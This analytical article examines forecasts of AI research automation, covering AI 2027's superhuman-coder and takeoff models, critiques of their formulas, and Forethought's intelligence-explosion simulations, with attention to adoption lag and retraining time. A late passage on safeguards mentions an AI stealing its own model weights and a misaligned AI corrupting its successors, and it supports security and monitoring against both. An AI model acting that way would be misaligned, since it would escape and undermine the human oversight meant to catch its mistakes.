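The two formulas give the same speedup at the start and the end, but different speedups in between. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, the speedup starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, it should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06, which made overall progress 2.03 times the 2024 rate instead of 1.43.

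### titotal's critique and the reply

A physicist who writes under the name titotal revealed the error in a long critique of the forecast published in June 2025. In a test called a backcast, titotal ran the time-horizon simulation backwards to see what it implied about the past. With Jurkovic's median inputs, the research speedup in 2022 was about 0.6. A speedup of 1 means no help from AI, so AI would have slowed research by about 40%. This contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 had made software progress 3% to 30% faster.

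This result comes from the mistaken formula, which shrinks the whole speedup towards zero when going backwards makes x negative. The intended formula shrinks only the extra speed, so the speedup falls towards 1 and never below it.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted the error, for which Lifland took responsibility. Correcting it in the time-horizon simulation moved Lifland's median about nine months later. The group then compared the corrected model's backcast of past speedups with six people's estimates and found it within the range of uncertainty. But all six were connected with the project, and their estimates were guesses rather than measurements. The comparison therefore shows only that the corrected formula fits the forecasters' beliefs about the past.

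titotal also criticized the forecast's treatment of superexponential growth, under which even infinitely many doublings take a finite time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, however short the initial time horizon. titotal thought it absurd that a model with an initial time horizon of a tiny fraction of a second would reach the same endpoint on the same date. The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the initial time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. The group also defended superexponential growth itself, arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth would never reach. This is a reason to expect growth to become superexponential eventually,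 but it doesn't establish when that would happen.

titotal also pointed out that the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation. The group agreed that the write-up had been unclear and that the RE-Bench step had little purpose, and it dropped the step from its next model. It still rejected titotal's broader view that people should not base decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. Its argument was that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

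The original simulation also mishandled diminishing returns. A research speedup of 2 means that software improves twice as fast as the same staff could manage at that moment without AI. By then they have found the easiest improvements, so without AI they would be slower than they were in 2024. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, that the simulation instead treated a speedup of 2 as making software improve twice as fast as before.

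Lifland had corrected this in a May 2025 update, which delayed the median by eight months under benchmarks-and-gaps and 13 months under the time-horizon method. With some smaller changes, the medians became March 2030 and February 2029. Correcting the interpolation as well moved the time-horizon median to November 2029, more than two years later than the original. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), smaller early speedups are also a large part of why the group's next model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later.

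### The missing adoption lag

Lifland and Jurkovic write in their summary of benchmarks-and-gaps that after the conversion they "add other potential slowdowns (e.g. adoption lag)", but they never give that lag a length. The other factors they describe are the slower growth from 2029, the speedups from AI and the internal-public gap. The time-horizon simulation has a setting for the internal-public gap, called "announcement delay", but none for adoption lag. titotal's step-by-step account of the code for both methods describes no adoption lag either. The published forecast therefore appears to have no separate allowance for it.

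Lifland and Jurkovic subtract the internal-public gap, which moves the superhuman coder's predicted arrival earlier. Their median estimate of the gap is about 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from 0.25 to 6 months. It is the only delay that the forecast gives a length.

Delays in adopting earlier systems affect when a superhuman coder arrives. If a laboratory takes six months to get the full benefit of each new model, it crosses the gaps with the speedup of a model six months old. Adding a few months of adoption lag to the final date would not fix the omission, because the milestone is the existence of a system with certain abilities. The time a laboratory needs to start using a superhuman coder affects only what happens afterwards.

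The conversion starts with a speedup based on estimates of how much AI was actually helping researchers. These estimates already reflect any lag in adopting AI. The final speedup assumes that the company has integrated the superhuman coder into its research, so the effect of any lag gradually disappears as the simulation moves from the first value to the second.

### The run without AI speedups

Lifland's May 2025 update includes a run with no AI R&D progress multiplier, so AI never speeds up research. Any finite adoption lag would put the superhuman coder's arrival between the dates given by the ordinary forecast and this run, because AI use affects the date in the simulation only through the research speedup. A lag replaces the current speedup with that of an older, usually less useful system, but even a laboratory that never adopted AI would have a speedup of 1, as in this run.

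Lifland published graphs comparing the forecasts with and without the speedups. titotal compared the original benchmarks-and-gaps runs using Lifland's inputs and found that removing the speedups delayed the median arrival date by four years, which would put it around the end of 2032.

A rough calculation shows where those years come from. It uses Lifland's median gaps, a starting speedup of 1.17 and a final one of 8.5, and supposes that AI saturates RE-Bench at the start of 2027, near the middle of Lifland's range. It leaves out the internal-public gap and the correction for diminishing returns:

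| Research speedup | Months from saturation to SC | Arrival of SC |
|---|---|---|
| As the code had it | 22 | October 2028 |
| As Lifland intended | 27 | March 2029 |
| None | 61 | February 2032 |

Without AI's help, the laboratory would cross 24 of the 42.5 months of gaps by January 2029, when the simulation halves the rate of progress. The remaining 18.5 months of progress would then take 37 calendar months. This slowdown accounts for nearly half the difference between the first row and the last, because the faster run finishes in 2028 and avoids it. A lag could therefore delay the superhuman coder's arrival by more than its own direct effect if it pushed the last stretch of progress past the start of 2029.

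The limit is far above the delay a realistic lag would cause, because it represents a laboratory that never benefits from AI. Correcting the interpolation lowers it from 39 months to 34 in this calculation. Allowing for diminishing returns would lower it further, because AI would then have less effect on the original date. The limit would not hold if learning to use new tools made researchers slower than they were without AI. It also leaves out effects beyond the research speedup, such as investors giving less money to companies that are slow to use their own systems.

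### FutureSearch's later date

FutureSearch broadly agreed with Lifland about when AI would saturate RE-Bench. Its median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was January 2032, mainly because it expected larger gaps after saturation. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained the differences in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* (2025), comparing the firm's estimates with the combined views of Lifland and Jurkovic.

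The largest difference, 14 months, was over working without feedback. Developers train models with ratings from people or other models, or with automatic tests of whether code runs correctly. Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, developing an AI to do it can hardly take much less time, because researchers would need about that long to produce training examples or check the results. This training delay would remain even if the laboratory adopted every new system immediately.

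Large codebases added another eight months. Lifland had treated them as an extension of the trend in time horizons, but FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a 500,000-line codebase was a different kind of task that might require new training methods and artificial training data. Cost and speed added seven months, because FutureSearch expected the price of running models to fall about tenfold a year, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic had relied on an estimate of fiftyfold. Unforeseen difficulties added ten months. Schwarz's main candidate for such a difficulty was communication between agents, which have to decide how to approach a project, divide the work and combine the results.

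Those reasons produce the 2032 median. FutureSearch then moved its overall forecast to November 2033 to allow for events outside the model, such as government intervention, a war that disrupts the industry, or legal trouble at a leading company. FutureSearch also doubted that laboratories would make superhuman coders their top priority. A company might put its best staff and computing power into products for customers and leave its internal coding tools for later. That would delay the superhuman coder and could also lengthen the adoption lag for earlier systems.

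## AI 2027's forecast of the year after the superhuman coder

AI 2027's forecasters expect superintelligence about a year after the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume in their takeoff forecast that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario. Their median date for superintelligence is then April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027.

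AI 2027 divides the year after the superhuman coder into three steps. The first ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which does the whole job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster, with 30 copies running for each of the company's human researchers. The second ends with a *superintelligent AI researcher*, whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. The third ends with *artificial superintelligence*, which has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

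### Dividing human-only time by the speedup

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the *human-only time*, which is how long the company's researchers would need to build the next system without using the AI they have just built. The number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed, so all the progress has to come from better software. The simulation then divides this time by the research speedup, which rises exponentially from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. If the human-only time is T and the speedup rises from m₀ to m₁ as the work advances, then

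calendar time = T × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

With the median inputs, the formula gives:

| Step | Human-only time | Research speedup | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |
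| Total | 118 years | | 10.3 months |

The forecast's median is about three months longer than this total because each step could take far longer than its median but can't take less than zero time.

The takeoff forecast avoids the mistake about diminishing returns in Lifland's original timelines model. Lifland explained on AXRP that the forecast compares people and AI at the same stage of progress, and that its estimate of how long humans alone would take already accounts for improvements getting harder to find.

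The human-only times are mostly guesses. The four years come from weighing several cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, which would make the first step instant. They gave a 25% chance that it would lack only skills that need no more computing power to train than coding skills, which would take people about two years. The remaining 60% covers skills that need much more computing power to train and gaps that need a scientific advance, each of which would take people about five years.

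The 19 years come from a calculation about diminishing returns. If the company has put in 10 years' worth of research when AI matches its median researcher, and 15 when AI matches its best, total research has grown by half. The next gap is twice as large, so the total must grow by half two more times, from 15 years to 33.75, which takes about 19 years. If getting from the median researcher to the best had taken 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years. The 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

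Lifland told AXRP that these times are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask people about them. FutureSearch's forecasters expected slower progress, with medians of 0.55 years for the first step and one year for the second, compared with 0.3 years for each in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. Lifland has since become more cautious too, giving AXRP a median of two years from an automated coder (an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff) to superintelligence.

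### How 100 times faster coding becomes a speedup of 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster. This is more than the 30 times in the definition of a superhuman coder because the company can also run many more copies than it has engineers. The rest of research would take about as long as before. If the mix of work stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give a fivefold research speedup only if coding had taken up about 81% of research time.

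They get to 5 by supposing that the company changes how it works:

| Change | Effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| Giving most computing power to the most important project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less computing power | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Designing more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots, because all the coders are copies of one AI | 0.8 to 1 times |
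| Combined | 5.8 times (90% interval 3.4 to 10) |

The first change has the largest effect. A company normally divides its chips among several teams, because a team that had all of them would leave them idle while it wrote code. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, raising the best team's share from 20% to 100% makes its project only about 1.5 times as fast. If coding takes almost no time, the team can start the next experiment as soon as the last one finishes, and the project goes about five times as fast. AI reduces waste by checking each experiment for bugs before it runs and stopping it once the result is clear.

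AI 2027 lowered the combined speedup from 5.8 to 5, partly because the same method, with the list of changes extended to the superhuman AI researcher, gave an implausible speedup of 417. It used 25 for that system instead. In the interviews used for the 25, researchers' estimates of the separate effects of abundant AI labour multiplied to about 14, but their estimates of the overall effect were about 5. Both comparisons suggest that multiplying separate gains overestimates the total, so the reduction to 5 may be too small. A starting speedup of 2.5 instead of 5 would lengthen the first step from 4.8 months to 7.5.

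Adoption lag could also delay every gain on the list, because each requires the company to change how it works, such as by taking chips away from most of its teams or redesigning its experiments. A company that only replaced its engineers' coding with AI would get a smaller speedup until it made those changes.

### The surveys behind the speedup of 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland used surveys to reach 25 in two other ways. In one, they first suppose that all the company's researchers work 30 times faster with the same chips. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, and the result depends on how much that slows them down.

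An informal Twitter poll with 185 responses asked how much ten times *more* computing power would help, and the median answer was in the range of 1.2 to 2 times. Only a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers asked about having ten times *less*. Their median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at leading companies uses more computing power, and estimated 22% for a thirtyfold cut. Thirty times 22% gives a speedup of about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make it nearly 8.)

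Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiplied by 3, which was a guess, for having 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. The 2.5 came from a survey of eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose median estimate was that a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by people as good as its median. A real company is somewhere in between, so they took the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5. They also guessed that having so many copies of one AI would cut the speed to between about 25% and 95% of what it would otherwise be. The result was 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.

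The other calculation uses Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025), which reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies who thought 30 times faster. The researchers expected computing power to limit experiments, and their estimates of the overall pace of AI progress ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to get the effect on software alone, then multiplied by the same 2.5 for worker quality, which gave 24.

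The two results are close but not independent, because both depend on the survey of eight people. Excluding the Twitter poll, which did not ask the relevant question, the estimate of 25 uses 19 people's answers and several guesses. The larger speedups also depend on the survey of eight, in which the median advantage of the best staff over the median staff was 3.25 times for skill at choosing and interpreting experiments alone. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such jumps beyond the best human, a factor of roughly ten, which raises the estimate from 25 to 250. A rougher extrapolation gives 2,000 for superintelligence.

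For all of these questions, respondents had to imagine a company that already had the extra workers or the better staff, so their answers are about how fast it would go, not how long adoption would take.

### Where the forecast leaves out time

In the simulation, research becomes five times faster on the day the superhuman coder arrives, but that estimate assumes the company has already integrated the system into its research. Before then, the company would still have the help of its earlier systems, and staff who had already handed most of their coding to AI might adapt quickly. The later steps leave less time for integration, since each new system arrives within a few months of the last.

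The definition of the research speedup includes time for new researchers to adapt, but specifies none for the company that has to learn to use a new AI. The comparison company, which doesn't use AI, keeps hiring at the historical rate, so some of its staff would be hypothetical. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that new researchers are "allowed time to adapt to the company and AIs", which prevents the speedup from looking larger just because the comparison company is full of newcomers. The ratio could still describe a company halfway through adopting its AI, if someone measured it then. But Kokotajlo and Lifland assign the full ratio to the date of the milestone, which leaves out the adoption lag.

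The forecast omits training delay for a different reason. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because improved algorithms "can be almost immediately applied to train better AIs", while better chips take a long time to manufacture in quantity. The comparison is fair, but "almost immediately" leaves out the time spent on training itself. The forecast's last step takes 1.9 months, less than the three months Forethought estimated for training a leading model. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that in their scenario the company generally stops retraining from scratch after the superhuman coder and continues to train its existing models, which would shorten the delay but not remove it. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in 2026 that it had not been counting retraining time during takeoff, and found that including it makes takeoff somewhat slower.

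A more detailed model that Lifland began in early 2024 also leaves out the time needed to train a system with a new research result and start using that system. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a simulation in which research teams choose from a pool of 10,000 experiments, each with its own times for design, programming, running and analysis. AI can shorten every stage except the running time. When a team finishes analysing an experiment, the model immediately adds the gain to effective compute and raises the speedups for later work.

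### The objection from Amdahl's law

Critics have mostly objected to the size of the speedups. By Amdahl's law, research can become 2,000 times faster only if the work that AI does not speed up is less than 0.05% of the total. Steve Newman raised this objection in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), noting that AI development also includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. In the comments on the post, he gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work goes hardly any faster, which limits the overall speedup to a factor of about 100.

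Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection. They reply that AI can also make each experiment more valuable, so the time taken by today's tasks does not limit progress. Suppose carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up. By Amdahl's law, they can then run at most twice as many experiments. But if AI chooses experiments that teach the company ten times as much, progress is at least ten times faster even if the number of experiments stays the same.

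Newman thought this reply was flawed because research involves many activities, and better choices in one cannot make up for slow work in all the others. Newman also expected the ability to choose experiments well to develop late. That delay matters most for the first step, because a superhuman coder need not be good at choosing experiments, and the estimate of 5 excludes any help it might give in choosing them.

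Ryan Greenblatt gave a stronger answer: by definition, a superhuman AI researcher outperforms people at any task that would otherwise hold research back, so once it exists, people no longer have to do those tasks slowly. Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew the objection in its original form, but noted that milestones defined this broadly might take longer to reach. Newman still doubted the largest speedups, since even a minor shortage of computing power or human data could prevent them.

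Computing power is the more serious limit, but Greenblatt thought that much better choices of experiments and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of it more than 100 times as useful. This estimate extrapolates from differences between human researchers, and nobody has measured whether the trend continues beyond the best of them.

### Whether the reply also covers delay

A laboratory benefits from an AI's better choices of experiments only once it acts on them, so better experiments do not answer an objection about adoption lag. Laboratories could take longer to hand over these choices than to hand over coding, because engineers can test code in minutes, while managers who let an AI decide how to use thousands of chips may wait weeks to learn whether it chose well.

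The reply is more convincing about training delay. An AI that chooses research well can favour improvements that don't need retraining, and can put more improvements into each training run. The company would still have to wait for the run, but would gain more from it.

In the comments, Newman briefly raised adoption lag as an example of something the forecast might have missed. This is the time between AI becoming superhuman at every part of AI development and the whole organisation adopting it, though Newman added that the delay might not matter inside a leading laboratory. The example came up in an exchange about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Greenblatt had argued that unexpected difficulties would slow a company without AI just as much, so they would not change the speedup. That argument works for difficulties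 both companies face, such as failed experiments, but not for adoption lag, which only the company with AI faces.

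## Forethought's models of a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the supply of chips stays fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated how long people would need to reach each milestone and divided that time by the speedup they expected from AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) relied more on past trends in how much research it takes to improve AI software. Davidson had earlier built the Full Takeoff Model.

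Forethought's simulation begins once a company has deployed AI that fully automates its AI research. Forethought defines full automation as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster. It also assumes that the company never pauses to let people understand what is happening, check safety or assess legal risk. The adoption lag is therefore over before the simulation starts. If a laboratory needed six months to put the AI to work, the explosion would start six months later, but its forecast speed would hardly change.

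### Why r decides whether progress accelerates

The central quantity in the model is r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort so far doubles. Any improvement counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AIs that each write one research paper a month. At the start, the chips can run one AI, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. The same chips can then run two AIs, but the next doubling takes more papers because the easiest ideas are gone. The outcome depends on how many more:

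| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if r = 1.7 | Months | Papers needed if r = 0.63 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 18 | 4.5 |

Suppose the first doubling takes two months. When r is 1.7, each doubling requires 1.5 times as many papers as the last, but twice as many AIs are writing them, so it takes only 75% as long. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months. When r is 0.63, each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, with only twice as many AIs to write them, so progress slows. When r is exactly 1, the number of papers required and the number of AIs both double, so every doubling takes two months.

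Davidson and Houlden's formula is

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p reflects how much extra AI labour speeds up research when researchers get in one another's way and the computing power for experiments is fixed. In the example with papers, p is 1. Davidson and Houlden's median values imply 0.3, so doubling the labour makes research only 23% faster. Progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1, but more gradually. At r = 2.5, each doubling takes 12% less time than the one before, and the pace of progress doubles after five or six doublings.

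Forethought's median estimate for r is 1.2, at which each doubling takes only 3% less time than the one before. Forethought also assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, which it places 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated research. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance, and progress begins to slow.

The evidence for an r of 1.2 is thin. Davidson and Houlden started from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They raised it to 4 because better training also makes models more capable and because developers can improve a model after its main training. They then lowered it to 1.7 because the supply of chips would no longer be growing, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before full automation. Any of these adjustments could be wrong by enough to move r across the threshold of 1. Their range for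 r is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly says that earlier estimates give a substantial probability that r is above 1 but rest on weak data and poorly specified models.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few algorithmic changes that help more at larger training scales. With a fixed supply of chips, that scale would stop growing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says this could halve r and might well block the explosion. Halving an r of 1.2 would make progress slow down from the start, but it would count part of the effect twice, because Davidson and Houlden had already lowered r for a similar reason.

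### The odds of compressing years into one

Davidson and Houlden estimate that full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. One of their calculations uses the same economic model as the simulation. In it, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and making each think 30 times faster multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined factor of 15. Estimates from surveys ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

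Forethought assumes that software has been doubling every three months, so at the median initial speedup of 8 it doubles every 11 days. Forethought also attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so eight years' worth of software progress counts as four years of AI progress. The median initial speedup would therefore fit more than three years of AI progress into one, even if progress never accelerated further. This result depends on the starting value, which is largely a judgement based on surveys, and running thousands of simulations with different inputs would not remove that dependence.

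The table shows the results of the main simulation and two variants:

| Progress at recent rates | Main simulation | With retraining | With a gradual rise in the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within 1 year | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | 17% | 19% | 32% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

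Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast, based on a rough conversion between milestones. The chance of the most extreme outcomes depends heavily on how far away the limits of software are. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the authors accepted that the true uncertainty about those limits is much wider than the simulated range. A wider range would put more probability on very large explosions.

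### What the gradual rise represents

In the main simulation, the full speedup applies from the first day. In the gradual variant, AI initially makes software progress 10% faster, and the speedup then rises in a straight line over five years to its full value. Davidson and Houlden describe this as AI improving from today's systems to full automation. Growing computing power drives the rise, and they chose five years because they expect computing power for AI development to keep growing rapidly for about that long. The five years therefore represent improving capability and include no delay for adoption, so each improvement speeds up research as soon as it exists.

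Davidson and Houlden think the odds are higher in this variant because they also changed two other assumptions. They raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the limits three orders of magnitude further away, because the simulation starts earlier, when more easy improvements remain. The higher odds therefore don't mean that a slow start makes an explosion larger.

Forethought reports results only for a five-year rise. A rough calculation with its formula and median values suggests that a ten-year rise would make little difference. The fastest year would contain about seven years of AI progress instead of eight, and software would get halfway to its limits about five months later.

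The effect is small partly because the formula lets research labour grow in proportion to the quality of AI software from the first doubling, as if AI were already doing all the research. In reality, people would still be doing most of it when AI adds only 10%, and better software would not increase their numbers. In the calculation, the feedback between software quality and research labour takes software most of the way to its limits before even the five-year rise is complete. If the feedback instead strengthened as AI took over more of the work, the results would be more sensitive to the length of the rise, whether the cause was slow adoption or slow improvement.

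### Whether retraining would block the explosion

Forethought's analysis of training delay divides each generation of AI into two steps: improving the software and training the next model. For overall progress to go twice as fast, both steps must take half as long.

Suppose software has to double N times before the pace of research doubles. The company also has to halve its training time. It can do this by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation, so it needs N + 1 doublings in total. With Forethought's median of N = 5, the company needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If N were 1, acceleration would take twice as long, so retraining slows the fastest explosions most.

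Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulation by replacing the exponent e = p(1/r − 1) with e/(1 + |e|). The odds barely changed, and some rose by a point or two. One likely reason is that the new exponent also softens the slowdown when r is below 1, on the assumption that a company can make its training runs longer as progress slows.

Forethought's spreadsheet model gives a much larger delay. In this model, full automation arrives while training runs are still long, and software progress is already about ten times faster than in 2025. Half the computing power goes to research and half to further training. The table shows how many months software takes to reach infinity, which stands in for whatever limit it would really reach:

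| Doublings needed to double the pace (N) | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With a 100-day run, the explosion takes about three times as long. The AI's productivity depends on all the effective computation used to train it, and new training takes a while to add much to the first 100 days. The total is only 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, but 13 times by day 200. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter beforehand or the company makes large gains that need no retraining. The 20% estimate assumes that runs have been getting shorter all along. The spreadsheet is more relevant the more suddenly full automation arrives.

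### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

Companies partly choose how long a training run lasts. Forethought points out that they weigh the value of finishing early against other considerations, such as the price of computing power. When progress is fast, a model trained over three months would be out of date by the time it was finished, so companies would have a strong reason to train for less time. Gains in training efficiency would also make shorter runs possible. Cutting a 90-day run to under three days takes five halvings, or a 32-fold gain in efficiency, and Davidson and Houlden's median estimate allows for a gain of 11 orders of magnitude.

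However, each halving of the computation needed for training may require more software progress than Forethought assumes. It takes one doubling of training efficiency, but N counts doublings in software's usefulness for research. Davidson and Houlden estimate that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two of those. On that conversion, retraining would raise the number of doublings from five to about seven. Acceleration would still happen, but it would take about 40% longer instead of 20%.

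Physical limits on speed are a more serious problem. Halving the computation halves the training time only if the company can spread the remaining work efficiently over the same chips. Forethought warns that if it can't, retraining could slow the explosion much more. Some training may be hard to spread out. For example, if a model learns from projects that take it two days, extra chips let it attempt more projects at once, but the company must still wait two days for the first results. This example is an inference, but it is especially relevant to AI research, where the most valuable projects tend to be long.

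The argument also covers only stages that better software can shorten, so it answers the objection about retraining but doesn't remove delays with other causes. For example, if each 12-month generation includes two weeks of fixed-length safety tests, better software couldn't make the cycle more than 26 times faster.

### Adoption after full automation

Full automation should remove much of the human adoption lag, because researchers no longer have to learn which tasks to hand over, write instructions or fit an AI into their habits. A better model then replaces another AI, which can prepare the tools and documentation for it. This is an inference from the definition of full automation, and it applies only after the company has replaced its human researchers with the first fully automated system.

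That first transition may matter more if the explosion begins earlier. In 2026, Forethought proposed that the explosion be counted as starting when a company's AIs, working alone, would make about as much progress as its human researchers working without AI. Forethought guesses that people and AI together might then be ten times as productive as the people alone, because their strengths differ. The company would get that gain only if people and AI worked well together, so it would still need to adapt its human workflow at that stage.

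A lack of training data could also slow the explosion. Forethought argues that an AI that matches people at today's research will have learned from millions of human-written explanations and examples. When it invents a new technique, no such material exists, so it may understand the technique less well than the one it replaces. The AI's developer can have it produce millions of practice examples, but this takes time and computing power. Forethought would be surprised if this and other data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long.

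Limited computing power can also delay the full benefit. The chips that trained a model could run a very large number of copies, but early versions might need to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Forethought notes that ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Until the AI needed less computing power to run, the company would have to decide how many chips to take from experiments, training and customers. This last point is an inference, though the spreadsheet model also divides computing power between research and training.

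Testing, security and approval remain because they are meant to protect people from mistakes or misuse by the AI. Forethought recommends that companies assess whether a new system could automate AI research before they train and deploy it. It also recommends that companies have security strong enough to stop hostile governments and the AI itself from stealing the model before AI speeds up software progress beyond some threshold, such as five times the recent pace. Other safeguards include monitoring to prevent a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors, and outside approval for high-stakes decisions. Forethought does not estimate how long these measures would take.

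Even a short wait would matter at the speeds in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Anthropic's chief executive has suggested a legal waiting period of up to 90 days. If software doubles every 11 days, 90 days is enough for about eight doublings, which Davidson and Houlden count as a year of AI progress at recent rates. A company could keep using its previous model for research during the wait, so it would lose only the new model's extra speed.

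## Two opposed arguments about how slowly organisations adopt AI

The models by Davidson, Epoch, the AI Futures Project and Forethought don't specify a separate length for adoption lag. Two widely read arguments suggest very different lengths. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that organisations take decades to reorganise around a new technology, and that the same will be true of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that companies are slow to adopt weak AI systems but could very quickly adopt one that works like a remote colleague. Both arguments are mainly about the wider economy, so they don't apply directly to an AI laboratory.

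### Four stages at different speeds

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish *invention* (new AI methods, such as large language models), *innovation* (products that use them), *adoption* (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and *diffusion* (the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to firms, laws and social norms). Each stage has its own speed limits, so AI can improve quickly while its effects spread slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades.

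Narayanan applied a version of this scheme to programming in a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Models are improving rapidly, coding agents have turned their capabilities into a product, and programmers have learned more disciplined ways of directing the agents. In the last stage, which Narayanan calls adaptation, the industry reorganises. Companies might, for example, write their own software instead of buying it. Narayanan says this stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software engineering.

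The main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else, which did not work. It took 40 years to develop factories organised around the assembly line, with new ways of training and hiring workers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. A major reason is safety, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. A tool for predicting sepsis, from the company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

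Making a product available doesn't mean people will use it. AI as Normal Technology, the pair's newsletter, noted in September 2025 that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5 with a feature that chose the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose sharply. The example supports the distinction between availability and use, but it also shows that the lag between them can shrink quickly when a better product removes its cause.

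### What the argument implies for AI laboratories

In this argument, decades pass between a new capability and its effects on the economy, but a laboratory that uses its own model to develop the next one is still at the invention stage. When Kapoor and Narayanan discuss AI research, they mostly describe bottlenecks. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with three AI 2027 authors, both sides agree that when AI automates part of the research process, something else will hold back the rest, so research will accelerate, but not dramatically.

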